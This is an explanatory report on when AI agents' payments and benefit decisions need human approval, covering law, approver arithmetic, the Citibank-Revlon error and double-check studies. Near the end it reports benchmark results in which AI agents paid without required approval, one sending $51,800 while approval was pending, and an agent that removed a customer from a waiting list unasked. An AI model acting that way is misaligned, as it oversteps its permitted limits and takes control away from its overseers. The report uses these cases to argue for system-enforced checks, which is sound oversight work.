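| **T1** | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person, who is already in charge | Drafts an email to a client |
| **T2** | Carries out a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person | Fills in a loan application but pauses before each change to the system |
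| **T3** | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | A person, at the agent's request | Closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades and escalates the rest |
| **T4** | Acts within fixed limits without approval at the time | The system, which moves to a tested safe state and tells a person afterwards | Declines or approves card payments in milliseconds |

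An agent with no defined limits or fallback gets the label U, for "unprofiled". The draft treats the missing profile as a problem to fix, not as a sixth tier.

An approval gate on every payment is T2, while confidence-based routing is T3 because the agent decides which cases reach a person. The draft assigns tiers by what people actually do, so a deployment configured as T2 counts as T3 if the approval log shows approvers accepting proposals by reflex. To detect this, the draft suggests checking how long approvals take and how often approvers edit or reject proposals, and running tests with planted errors.

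A system in a higher tier can be less dangerous than one in a lower tier. Hsu and colleagues point out that an autonomous agent that can only read records poses less risk, judged by its actions alone, than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They also think a T4 system with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable. That is a good argument for spending money on limits before spending it on approvers. The argument is weaker for benefit decisions, where a safe state is hard to define and certainly can't mean stopping all payments.

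### What the law requires

Some decisions need a person whatever the break-even rule suggests. The rules below are those in force or pending in December 2026.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of benefits or credit would normally be covered, but a payment to a company would not. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the result.

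An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by putting a person at the end of the process. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used to accept or refuse applicants, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation whose officers nearly always follow an AI agent's eligibility score should expect the argument that the score is itself the decision.

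Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the following day that negotiation with the European Parliament comes next. The existing article applies until the institutions agree on a text.

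The UK now generally allows organisations to make significant decisions without a person, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health information. A UK lender can therefore refuse an ordinary loan automatically, but it needs someone who can reconsider the refusal if the applicant asks.

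Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. Providers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve each output, except for some uses of biometric identification.

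These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published on 24 July postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including credit assessment (National Law Review), and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Anyone designing an approval step therefore has no official standard for meeting Article 14 yet.

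US banking guidance is less demanding. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk of loss from relying on faulty or misused models. The new letter, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such tools. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

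In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. The OCC suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure and their freedom to act, and notes that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts text. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the level of human involvement may depend on consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume, among other factors. The law firm also stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. An examiner may still ask why a bank has no person approving an agent's payments.

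### What makes a person's involvement meaningful

The rules on automated decisions in both the GDPR and the UK Act depend on whether a person really takes part. EU data protection authorities said in guidance on Article 22 that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EDPS, drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, describes four conditions for effective human oversight. The operator needs a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions are more useful to a designer than the word "meaningful", but they are not a legal test.

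A benefits officer who sees only "Refuse: income over limit" doesn't have enough information to judge the decision. She needs to see the payslips and how the agent counted them. She also lacks the freedom to disagree if each override needs a written justification while each approval needs one click. Oversight can also lack authority. In 2020 the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower results than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

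Approvers also need to want to correct wrong decisions, which is harder to arrange. Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, which the EDPS summarises. Some participants saw an AI system's recommendations and others did not. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implied. An approver whose manager wants fewer benefit awards may let a wrongful refusal through despite having the power to correct it.

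An approval log can show when an approval step is catching no errors. If 1% of proposals are wrong, an approver who makes no mistakes would reject about ten in every thousand. An approver who has accepted a thousand in a row is almost certainly missing errors, unless the agent makes far fewer errors than the organisation believes.

### The case against a human gate

In the running example, the approver catches 70 of the 100 errors but also stops 198 correct payments, so the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 228. The approval step is worthwhile only because stopping a correct payment usually costs much less than releasing a wrong one.

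When the two mistakes are equally bad, the comparison is simpler. Suppose an agent decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer corrects half of those errors but also changes 2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 196 errors and brings the total to 296. Review reduces the number of errors only if p·d is greater than (1 − p)·f, where p is the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, d is the share of those the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly changes. This condition gets harder to meet as agents improve. For this agent, a reviewer who catches half the errors reduces the total only by wrongly changing fewer than about 1% of correct decisions.

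In an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh argue that adding a person to some processes will cause more errors. They would reserve human review for consequential decisions, such as approving a reimbursement, and use only periodic checks for trivial ones. Their example of a process that review would harm is software that removes noise from photographs. A benefit office does very different work, but the arithmetic above suggests that adding a person can cause more errors there too.

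Review also delays every correct proposal, and the break-even rule leaves out the cost of that delay unless somebody adds it to c. Holding a $10,000 payment for two days costs the supplier about $4.40 if it borrows at 8% a year, slightly more than the review itself costs. A family waiting for food benefits may suffer far more. A system must accept or decline card payments in milliseconds, which leaves no time for a person to approve them.

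Requiring a person's approval can also make an organisation less careful about the AI system itself. The EDPS warns that organisations may put off proper testing because they assume people will catch the errors. It gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers relied on doctors to notice the errors, but many doctors lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

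### Evidence on people and AI together

The best evidence for this case is a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in tasks where people chose between options, as approvers do. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

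The result depended on whether people or the AI system did better alone. Where the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations, but where people were better, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI system 73% and the two together 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI system is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the system when it is right.

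Two later trials by Goh and colleagues tested doctors with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. In the first (2024), 50 doctors worked through diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In the second (2025), 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Neither trial found that doctors using GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone, and current models are much stronger.

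People also judge less accurately when an AI's suggestion is wrong, which is the case an approval step is meant to catch. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were incorrect, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

### The reply

These results are a serious objection to having a person review every decision, and I think they are decisive for small, reversible payments that an accurate agent prepares. They are a weaker objection to requiring approval for a few chosen decisions.

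The experiments mostly measured average performance, counting every error of the same kind equally. We cannot tell from them whether real approvers stop the few large errors that cause most of the loss, so an organisation has to test that on its own staff.

An approver can also find out things the agent does not know. In many of the experiments, the person and the AI system judged the same material, so the person had little to add. But an approver can count the laptops or call a supplier on a number already in the file, and a caseworker can ask a claimant why her income jumped in March. These checks are a better use of a person than repeating the agent's arithmetic, and the bird experiment suggests requiring approval for decisions where people have this kind of advantage.

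How long families wait depends partly on which decisions need a person's approval. An agency could let its agent award benefits automatically, and require approval only for refusals, suspensions and debts. If 8,000 of 10,000 proposals are awards, those 8,000 families do not have to wait for a reviewer, and a person still looks at each of the 2,000 cases in which the agent proposed to leave somebody without support. Some awards will be wrong, and the agency may later have to write off the money or ask for it back, so it would still want to check a sample of them.

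## Choosing the number of approvers and keeping their checks independent

Some decisions need more than one approver. In the running example, one approver misses 30 of the 100 wrong payments each month. If just one of those 30 could cost millions, an organisation will probably want a second approver. The second approver helps less if both people tend to miss the same errors.

### Two approvers who err independently

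Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), set out a simple model of this choice in which reviewers sometimes misjudge proposals and tell each other only whether they accept or reject them. Suppose each reviewer accepts a given type of proposal with probability p, independently of the others.

If both reviewers must accept, the proposal goes through with probability p². If one acceptance is enough, it goes through when the first reviewer accepts it (probability p) or when the first rejects it and the second accepts it (probability (1 − p) × p), which gives a total probability of p(2 − p).

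The approver in the running example accepts 30% of wrong payments and 98% of correct ones. If two such approvers must both agree, a wrong payment gets through with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so 9 of the 100 wrong payments go out instead of 30. A correct payment gets through with probability 0.98² = 0.9604, so the approvers stop about 392 of the 9,900 correct payments instead of 198. If either approver can release a payment, a wrong one gets through with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 and a correct one with probability 1 − 0.02² = 0.9996, so 51 wrong payments go out and the approvers stop about 4 correct ones.

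| Arrangement | Wrong payments released | Correct payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **One approver** | 30 | 198 |
| **Both of two must approve** | 9 | 392 |
| **Either of two may approve** | 51 | 4 |
| **Any two of three must approve** | 22 | 12 |
| **All three must approve** | 3 | 582 |

Requiring any two of three approvers to accept a payment leads to fewer wrong approvals and fewer wrong rejections than using a single approver, because one person's mistake no longer decides the outcome. If each approver independently accepts with probability p, the payment is accepted with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The first term covers the three ways exactly two people can accept, and the second covers all three accepting. The work is less than three times that of a single approver because the third person reviews a payment only when the first two disagree, which happens for about 430 payments a month.

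Few organisations would deliberately let either of two approvers release a payment alone, except perhaps for emergency grants, where a day's delay may do more harm than an undeserved payment. But many probably allow it by accident. An employee whose payment one manager has rejected can take it to another who doesn't know about the rejection. An AI agent that resubmits rejected proposals does the same thing faster. If each attempt reaches a new approver, the chance that a wrong payment gets through rises from 30% on the first attempt to 51% by the second and 66% by the third. A rejection should stay attached to the proposal until somebody has dealt with the reason for it.

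To choose between requiring both approvals and accepting either one, Sah and Stiglitz suggest considering only the proposals on which two reviewers would disagree. Here those are 42 wrong payments and 388 correct ones. Stopping them all costs 388 × $50 = $19,400 and prevents 42 losses, so requiring both approvals is worthwhile if each wrong payment loses more than about $462. Below that figure, the organisation would be better off releasing a payment on one approval.

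That comparison leaves out the second approver's time. Suppose the second approver sees only the 9,732 payments that the first has passed, of which 30 are wrong. At $4 each, the reviews cost $38,928. The second approver catches 21 of the wrong payments but stops 194 more correct ones, which costs $9,702. The total is $48,630, or about $2,316 per error caught, compared with $713 for the first approver. A third approver would cost about $7,550 per error caught, because only 9 wrong payments would remain among about 9,500.

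Given these figures, a second approval makes sense for large payments but is wasteful for small ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) showed in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that as a group of reviewers grows, the best number of required approvals also grows, but by less than one for each person added. An office that keeps adding reviewers and requires all of them to sign will eventually block too many correct proposals.

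Sah and Stiglitz also concluded that enough reviewers, suitably arranged, could together make almost perfect decisions even if each did only slightly better than chance. In their model, only the cost of reviewing prevents this. In practice, another obstacle is that people who work together often make the same mistakes.

### Two approvers who make the same mistakes

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have had to put numbers on this problem. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. THERP starts with k, the chance that a person fails at a task when nothing has gone wrong before it. It then raises that chance if an earlier, related task has failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five equations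 are versions of a single formula:

**chance of failure after an earlier failure = a + (1 − a) × k**

Here a is the degree of dependence. At a = 0 the earlier failure has no effect on the chance of the later one, and at a = 1 it makes the later one certain. THERP sets a at 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high.

For two approvers, k is the second approver's own miss rate, which is 30% in the running example. At high dependence, the second approver misses 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65% of the 30 errors the first missed, so 19.5 still go out. The last column below assumes the second approver stops the same 194 correct payments at every level of dependence.

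| Dependence | a | Second approver misses | Wrong payments left | Second approval pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero** | 0 | 30% | 9 | $2,316 |
| **Low** | 1/20 | 33.5% | 10 | $2,438 |
| **Moderate** | 1/7 | 40% | 12 | $2,702 |
| **High** | 1/2 | 65% | 19.5 | $4,631 |
| **Complete** | 1 | 100% | 30 | Never |

A little dependence between two approvers' checks hardly matters. High dependence doubles the number of correct payments held up for each error caught. With complete dependence, the second approver catches no additional errors but still holds up correct payments.

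The weakest part of this calculation is the value of a, which sets the level of dependence. Yang and Park report that the handbook gave no documented basis for its values and recommended revising them when data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years. An organisation can use the table to see how much dependence would matter, but not to find out how dependent its own approvers are.

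Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure a. Student operators took a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power, and the researchers counted how often a student who failed at one step also failed at a later one. In the eight pairs they present as examples, the estimated dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%. Both pairs at 100% were neighbouring steps that used the same part of the display and the same page of the procedure. Across their data, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two steps used different parts of the display and 40 points lower when the type of task differed. It was 28 points higher when the steps called for different kinds of thinking, perhaps because such steps were often successive phases of one job.

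These results are preliminary. Each of the eight estimates comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures, so one student's unusually poor performance could have changed it greatly. The experiment also measured one person doing two tasks, not two people checking the same work. It gives some support to the idea that dependence varies with how the work is laid out, but a finance department could not use its estimates.

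### The Revlon payment

Three people failed to catch Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders in 2020 because they all held the same false belief. The Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), describes how it happened.

Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016, and Citibank acted as the lenders' agent, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on. In August 2020 some lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a newer one, so Revlon had to pay them the interest they had earned so far. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay interest to all the lenders at once. It did not intend to repay any of the loan itself, which was not due until 2023.

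The easiest, and perhaps the only, way to pay the interest in Citibank's loan software was to enter the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The staff then had to override the software's default setting to send the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account" inside the bank. Otherwise, the software would wire the principal to the lenders along with the interest.

Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure, in which three people had to review a payment before it went out. The maker was an employee of Wipro, a contractor based in India. The checker was a Wipro team manager, who had also told the maker to start work on the transaction. The approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

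To keep the principal inside the bank, the maker had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". The maker, the checker and the approver all believed that the "principal" field was enough, so the maker filled in only that field and the other two passed the entry. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but did not show the amount. The interest did have to leave the bank, so the warning gave them little reason to stop.

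Citibank sent the $894 million on 11 August, found the error during reconciliation the next morning, and asked for the money back. Investors thought Revlon was deeply insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so any lender that returned the money would swap full repayment for a claim worth perhaps a quarter as much. Some lenders still returned roughly $385 million, according to Fox Business' *Judge lets Revlon lenders keep Citi’s botched $500M payment*. The managers acting for the other lenders refused to return about $500 million.

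In 2021 a district court let the lenders keep the money, under a New York rule that sometimes protects a creditor who is mistakenly paid money it is owed. The Second Circuit overturned the decision in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and because they were not yet entitled to repayment. American Banker's *Citi's $500 million win holds, with Revlon lenders denied review* reported that the court then refused the lenders' request for a larger group of judges to review the ruling. All ten remaining creditors signed an agreement to return the money, according to Bloomberg's *Citigroup's $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank's Victory* (2022).

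If each of the three reviewers had an independent 30% chance of missing the error, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But their checks weren't independent on this point, and each reviewer could have studied the screen for an hour and still approved the payment. A fourth reviewer with the same training would probably have approved it too.

Six-eye approval may still have caught many typing errors at Citibank, since two people rarely make those in the same place. But extra approvers can't catch errors that come from a false belief they all share. Suppose the first approver misses 30 errors each month, of which 10 come from a misunderstanding the whole team shares and 20 are ordinary slips. If a second approver catches 14 of the slips, 16 errors remain. A third would reduce that to about 12, but no number of approvers from that team would reduce it below 10.

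### What experiments on second checks have found

The most detailed measurements come from hospitals, where many wards require two nurses to check a child's medicine. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer then compared the observations with patients' records to look for errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked each dose.

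Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did some form of double-check more than 90% of the time, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the checks were "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for instance by reading out the dose before the other had worked it out. For these doses, double-checking had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

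For another 1,577 doses, the rules left the choice to the nurses, who double-checked 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses (confidence interval 5% to 46%). People may check more carefully when they have chosen to do it. But the nurses may also have chosen doses or moments that differed in other ways, which an observational study can't rule out.

The nurses had understandable reasons for not checking independently. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found that when staff and time were short, nurses had come to use primed checks to get the two signatures the hospital required. Some nurses also thought it unnecessary to keep checking a familiar medicine. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An approver who has passed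 the same supplier's invoice every month for two years might well think the same.

Studies of double-checking by nurses have had mixed results. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned nurses to check medicines alone or in pairs in a simulated emergency, and the pairs identified more of the errors. A wider review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only thirteen studies, of which just three were of good quality, according to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only whether nurses followed the rule.

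The results outside hospitals are no more encouraging. In *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) searched for experiments in other fields and found nine, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Nine studies, most only of fair quality, are too few to prove that second checks fail, but they show how little evidence supports a rule that many industries follow. Watson and Sides, in *Check Mate*, also criticise the lack of evidence in high-hazard industries, where two-person checks may even form part of the formal case that a plant is safe.

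One likely reason for these poor results is that people make less effort when they share a task. In the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants watched an automated system for failures while doing other work, either alone or with a partner. When partners expected the researchers to judge only the team's performance, each found 25% fewer failures than someone working alone, and together they did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each did about as well as someone working alone, and together they did better than one person.

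A similar drop in effort would undo much of the benefit in the running example. If each approver's catch rate fell by a quarter, from 70% to 52.5%, two approvers would leave about 23 wrong payments instead of 9. This still assumes that they miss errors independently of each other.

In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also more accurate when they only had to match items than when they had to analyse and combine information.

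In an older experiment closer to office work, Barchard and Pace (*Preventing human error*, 2011) randomly assigned 195 students to enter data once, to enter it and then check it by eye, or to enter it twice and resolve any differences. The students who checked by eye left about thirty times as many errors as those who entered the data twice, and did not do significantly better than those who never checked. When people check a number by eye, they seem to read the number they expect to see.

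In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked sixty students to look for them, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. If the students had missed errors independently, groups of three should have found 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. The group meetings only pooled the errors that members had already found alone.

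The students had inspected the spreadsheet separately, so they can't have influenced one another at that stage. The shortfall more likely arose because some errors are hard for everybody to spot. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong payments in the running example are easy to spot, with a miss rate of 10%, and 40 are hard, with a miss rate of 60%. One approver misses 6 easy errors and 24 hard ones, for a total of 30, as before. A second approver, working alone, misses 10% of the 6 and 60% of the 24, which leaves 15 wrong payments instead of 9. In THERP's terms, that is a dependence of about 29%, between moderate and high.

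### How far this applies to payments and benefits

None of these experiments tested people who approve payments or benefit decisions for a living, so the numbers don't apply directly to that work. Some of the findings seem more likely to carry over than others.

The data-entry result probably transfers best to finance, because copying an account number from an invoice is nearly the same task. The finding about primed checks probably transfers too, even though approvers in finance rarely stand next to each other. A payment approver usually opens a form that somebody has already completed, with a colleague's approval showing at the top. Seeing these seems at least as suggestive as hearing a nurse read out a dose.

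The rail experiment suggests that second approvers will do better at matching tasks, such as checking the account number on a payment against the supplier file, than at tasks that require analysis, such as deciding whether a one-off back payment counts as monthly income. Officers who attended the same training may all get that decision wrong in the same way. A benefits agency should therefore be more cautious than a payments team about assuming that a second signature removes most of the remaining errors.

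Checkers may also catch more errors in large payments than the hospital results suggest. A nurse does these checks many times in a shift, on medicines that are nearly always right. A treasurer who approves two transfers a week has more time for each and more reason to worry about it. Nobody seems to have measured whether that makes treasurers better checkers.

### Ways to make approvals more independent

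**It helps to give the approvers different information.** Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources. By that definition, an approver who only rereads the maker's summary has not made a check. In the laptop example, one approver could compare the invoice with the contract while another compares it with the delivery note. At Citibank, an approver who didn't know about the three fields could still have stopped the payment by comparing the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million of interest that Revlon wanted to pay.

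Independent checks matter even more when an AI agent is the maker, because if the agent misreads an invoice, its summary will contain the same error. Two approvers who both rely on that summary share the error, and a second AI model that reads it may too.

If one approver looks only at the contract and another only at the delivery, each part of the case gets a single check. Both approvals are necessary, and neither backs up the other. It is better for both people to check the facts that matter most, such as the bank account and the amount, using separate evidence.

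**The second person should work out an answer before seeing the first one.** For a payment, the second person types the account number and amount from the original invoice without seeing what the maker entered, and software compares the two entries. Two people seldom mistype the same digit in the same way, so the comparison catches nearly every typing error. For a benefit claim, the second officer could calculate the claimant's monthly income from her payslips before seeing the agent's figure. An officer who sees the agent's figure of $2,100 first may only look for a way to reach it, but one who has already calculated $1,400 has to find out why the figures differ.

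Re-entry takes longer than reading, so an organisation may want it only for the few fields that determine where the money goes and how much is paid. Re-entry also can't detect an error in the source document. If a fraudster has put a false account number on the invoice, both people will copy that number and their entries will match.

**Hiding earlier approvals.** Approvers have less reason to look hard at a payment when they can see that a colleague has already approved it. The usual reason for showing earlier approvals is that approving in sequence lets the second approver skip payments the first has rejected, but this saves little work in the running example, where the first approver rejects only 268 of the 10,000 payments. Having both approvers review every payment separately would take 20,000 reviews instead of 19,732, about 1% more. At $4 a review, that adds $1,072 a month.

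Hiding the first approval also means that neither approver can use the other's check as an excuse to skip their own. The results of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* suggest going further and telling approvers that each will get feedback on their own decisions, not only on the team's.

If the two approvers disagree, a third person needs to see both answers and the reasons for them. Reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model can report only "accept" or "reject", but real approvers can also give a reason, such as "only 30 laptops arrived". A third person who reads that note should do much better than one who only casts a deciding vote.

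**Approvers should not report to each other.** Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. The EU's ban on using subordinates as verifiers guards against the same problem. Citibank's arrangement had a related weakness, because the checker had told the maker to begin and so was partly checking their own instructions.

Separate reporting lines protect against deference and against pressure from a shared manager, but not against shared ignorance. The approver in Delaware worked for a different company and in a different country from the maker and checker, but still had the same belief about the three fields. For an unusual transaction, an organisation could look for an approver who learned the task from a different source, or ask one approver to work from the written manual instead of memory. Citibank's manual required staff to fill in all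 three fields.

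## Building limits, role separation and automated checks into the system

Extra approvers and independent checks help only if the payment waits for them. An organisation can make an AI agent's payments wait in two ways. It can give the agent access to the bank account and instruct it to ask for approval before paying, or it can give the agent no means of paying and have separate software release the money once a person has approved the payment. The two arrangements produce different results only if the agent doesn't follow its instructions, because an agent with access to the account could then pay without approval.

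### How often agents pay without approval

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested how well four current models follow such instructions. The benchmark has 50 tasks set in two simulated banks, and each model attempted every task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in all. In half the tasks, the agent works with a simulated manager who supplies information, changes instructions, and grants or denies requests in an approval queue. The agent must check that the manager has granted a request before acting on it.

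Rupawalla audited approvals in nine of these tasks, covering fee waivers and any loan payments, transfers or draws above $25,000. In 255 attempts, agents carried out at least one of these actions, and in 41 of those attempts they had no matching approval.

| Model | Attempts with an audited action | Attempts that broke the approval requirement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 64 | 17 | 27% |
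| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 63 | 13 | 21% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 61 | 11 | 18% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 67 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | 255 | 41 | 16% |

In 31 of the 41 attempts, the agent had no earlier approval. In another five it paid more than the manager had approved, and in the remaining five it paid less.

In one of the overpayments, Gemini had approval to release $43,650 and then found evidence that the right figure was $51,800. It requested approval for the new amount, checked the queue and saw that the request was still pending. It sent the $51,800 anyway, 85 seconds later. The manager approved the larger amount about three minutes after the payment, but a refusal would have come too late to stop it. In another attempt at the same task, Gemini waited for approval before paying the same sum.

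Grok's clean record is encouraging but doesn't prove much, because a model that broke the rule 4% of the time would still have about a one in fifteen chance of getting through 67 attempts without a breach. The tasks are also simulations, so 16% is a poor guide to the rate in any particular office. If the agent in the running example skipped approval for 16% of its payments, wrong payments going out each month would rise from 30 to about 41, assuming the skipped payments were no more likely than the rest to be wrong.

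More importantly for design, the simulated bank carried out these transfers. Its approval requirement was an instruction to the agent, and the software that moved the money did not enforce it. If the software had checked for an approval, it would have refused the $51,800 transfer, and the agent could have sent it three minutes later.

Clearer instructions might reduce breaches, but an organisation would have to keep measuring whether they did. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from four other countries, warns that agents may bypass even system-level instructions in order to reach a goal. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's request. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not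 undo it.

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) ran the same models with and without a fixed software check before each payment. The models made 140 payments to recipients outside the policy in 76,842 runs without the check, and none in 69,297 runs with it. However, Uchibeke's own company developed the check.

### What the payment system has to enforce

Enforcement starts with separate accounts for the agent and the approver. The agent's account should be able to read the supplier file and create a proposal, but not approve or release a payment or change its own permissions. The agent should also be unable to use the approver's session. If it works through the approver's login, any approval it gives will be recorded as the approver's.

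Separation of duties also applies between agents. An agent that prepares payments shouldn't be able to change suppliers' bank details, even if the only alternative is to give that job to a second agent with its own account. Separate accounts limit what each agent can do, but they don't make either a good check on the other, because two agents built on the same model may misread the same letter in the same way.

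The Australian guidance gives a hypothetical example of the risk of broad access. An organisation gives a procurement agent access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the agent's permissions only once, at the start. An intruder who gains control of one minor tool then has all the agent's powers, and the logs look normal because a trusted account carried out every action. CyberScoop reports that the agencies want each agent to have its own verified identity and short-lived credentials. They also want system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval.

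The system must also tie each approval to one exact action. *AI-GRACE* (2026) describes a bank design in which an approval covers the account, payee, amount, currency, execution date and conditions of validity. The payment software compares all of these details of the payment with the approval before any money moves.

EU payment law already uses this idea for bank customers. Under *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a payment provider must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment becomes invalid if either changes. For a batch of payments, the code must match the total and the list of payees.

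An approval for a batch of payments, such as a supplier run or a payroll, should cover every line, because the total and the payees can match even when the individual amounts are wrong. In one Bank-World task, the agent had to divide $40,000 among three business partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, it paid out exactly $40,000 but gave one partner $165 too much and the others $96.25 and $68.75 too little.

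Exact matching stops some correct payments. In the five Bank-World underpayments, GPT-6.1 Sol paid off a truck loan with $33,953.34, the correct amount, although the approval was for $33,973.81. A strict system would refuse the payment over the $20.47 difference. Where interest changes the final figure daily, the approver could instead approve a narrow range and a deadline.

An approval should also lapse when the facts behind it change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that a company approves for payment shortly before blocking the supplier. The payee and amount still match, but the reason for approving the payment no longer holds. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the state of the records at the time, gives it an expiry date, and lets the agent use it only once.

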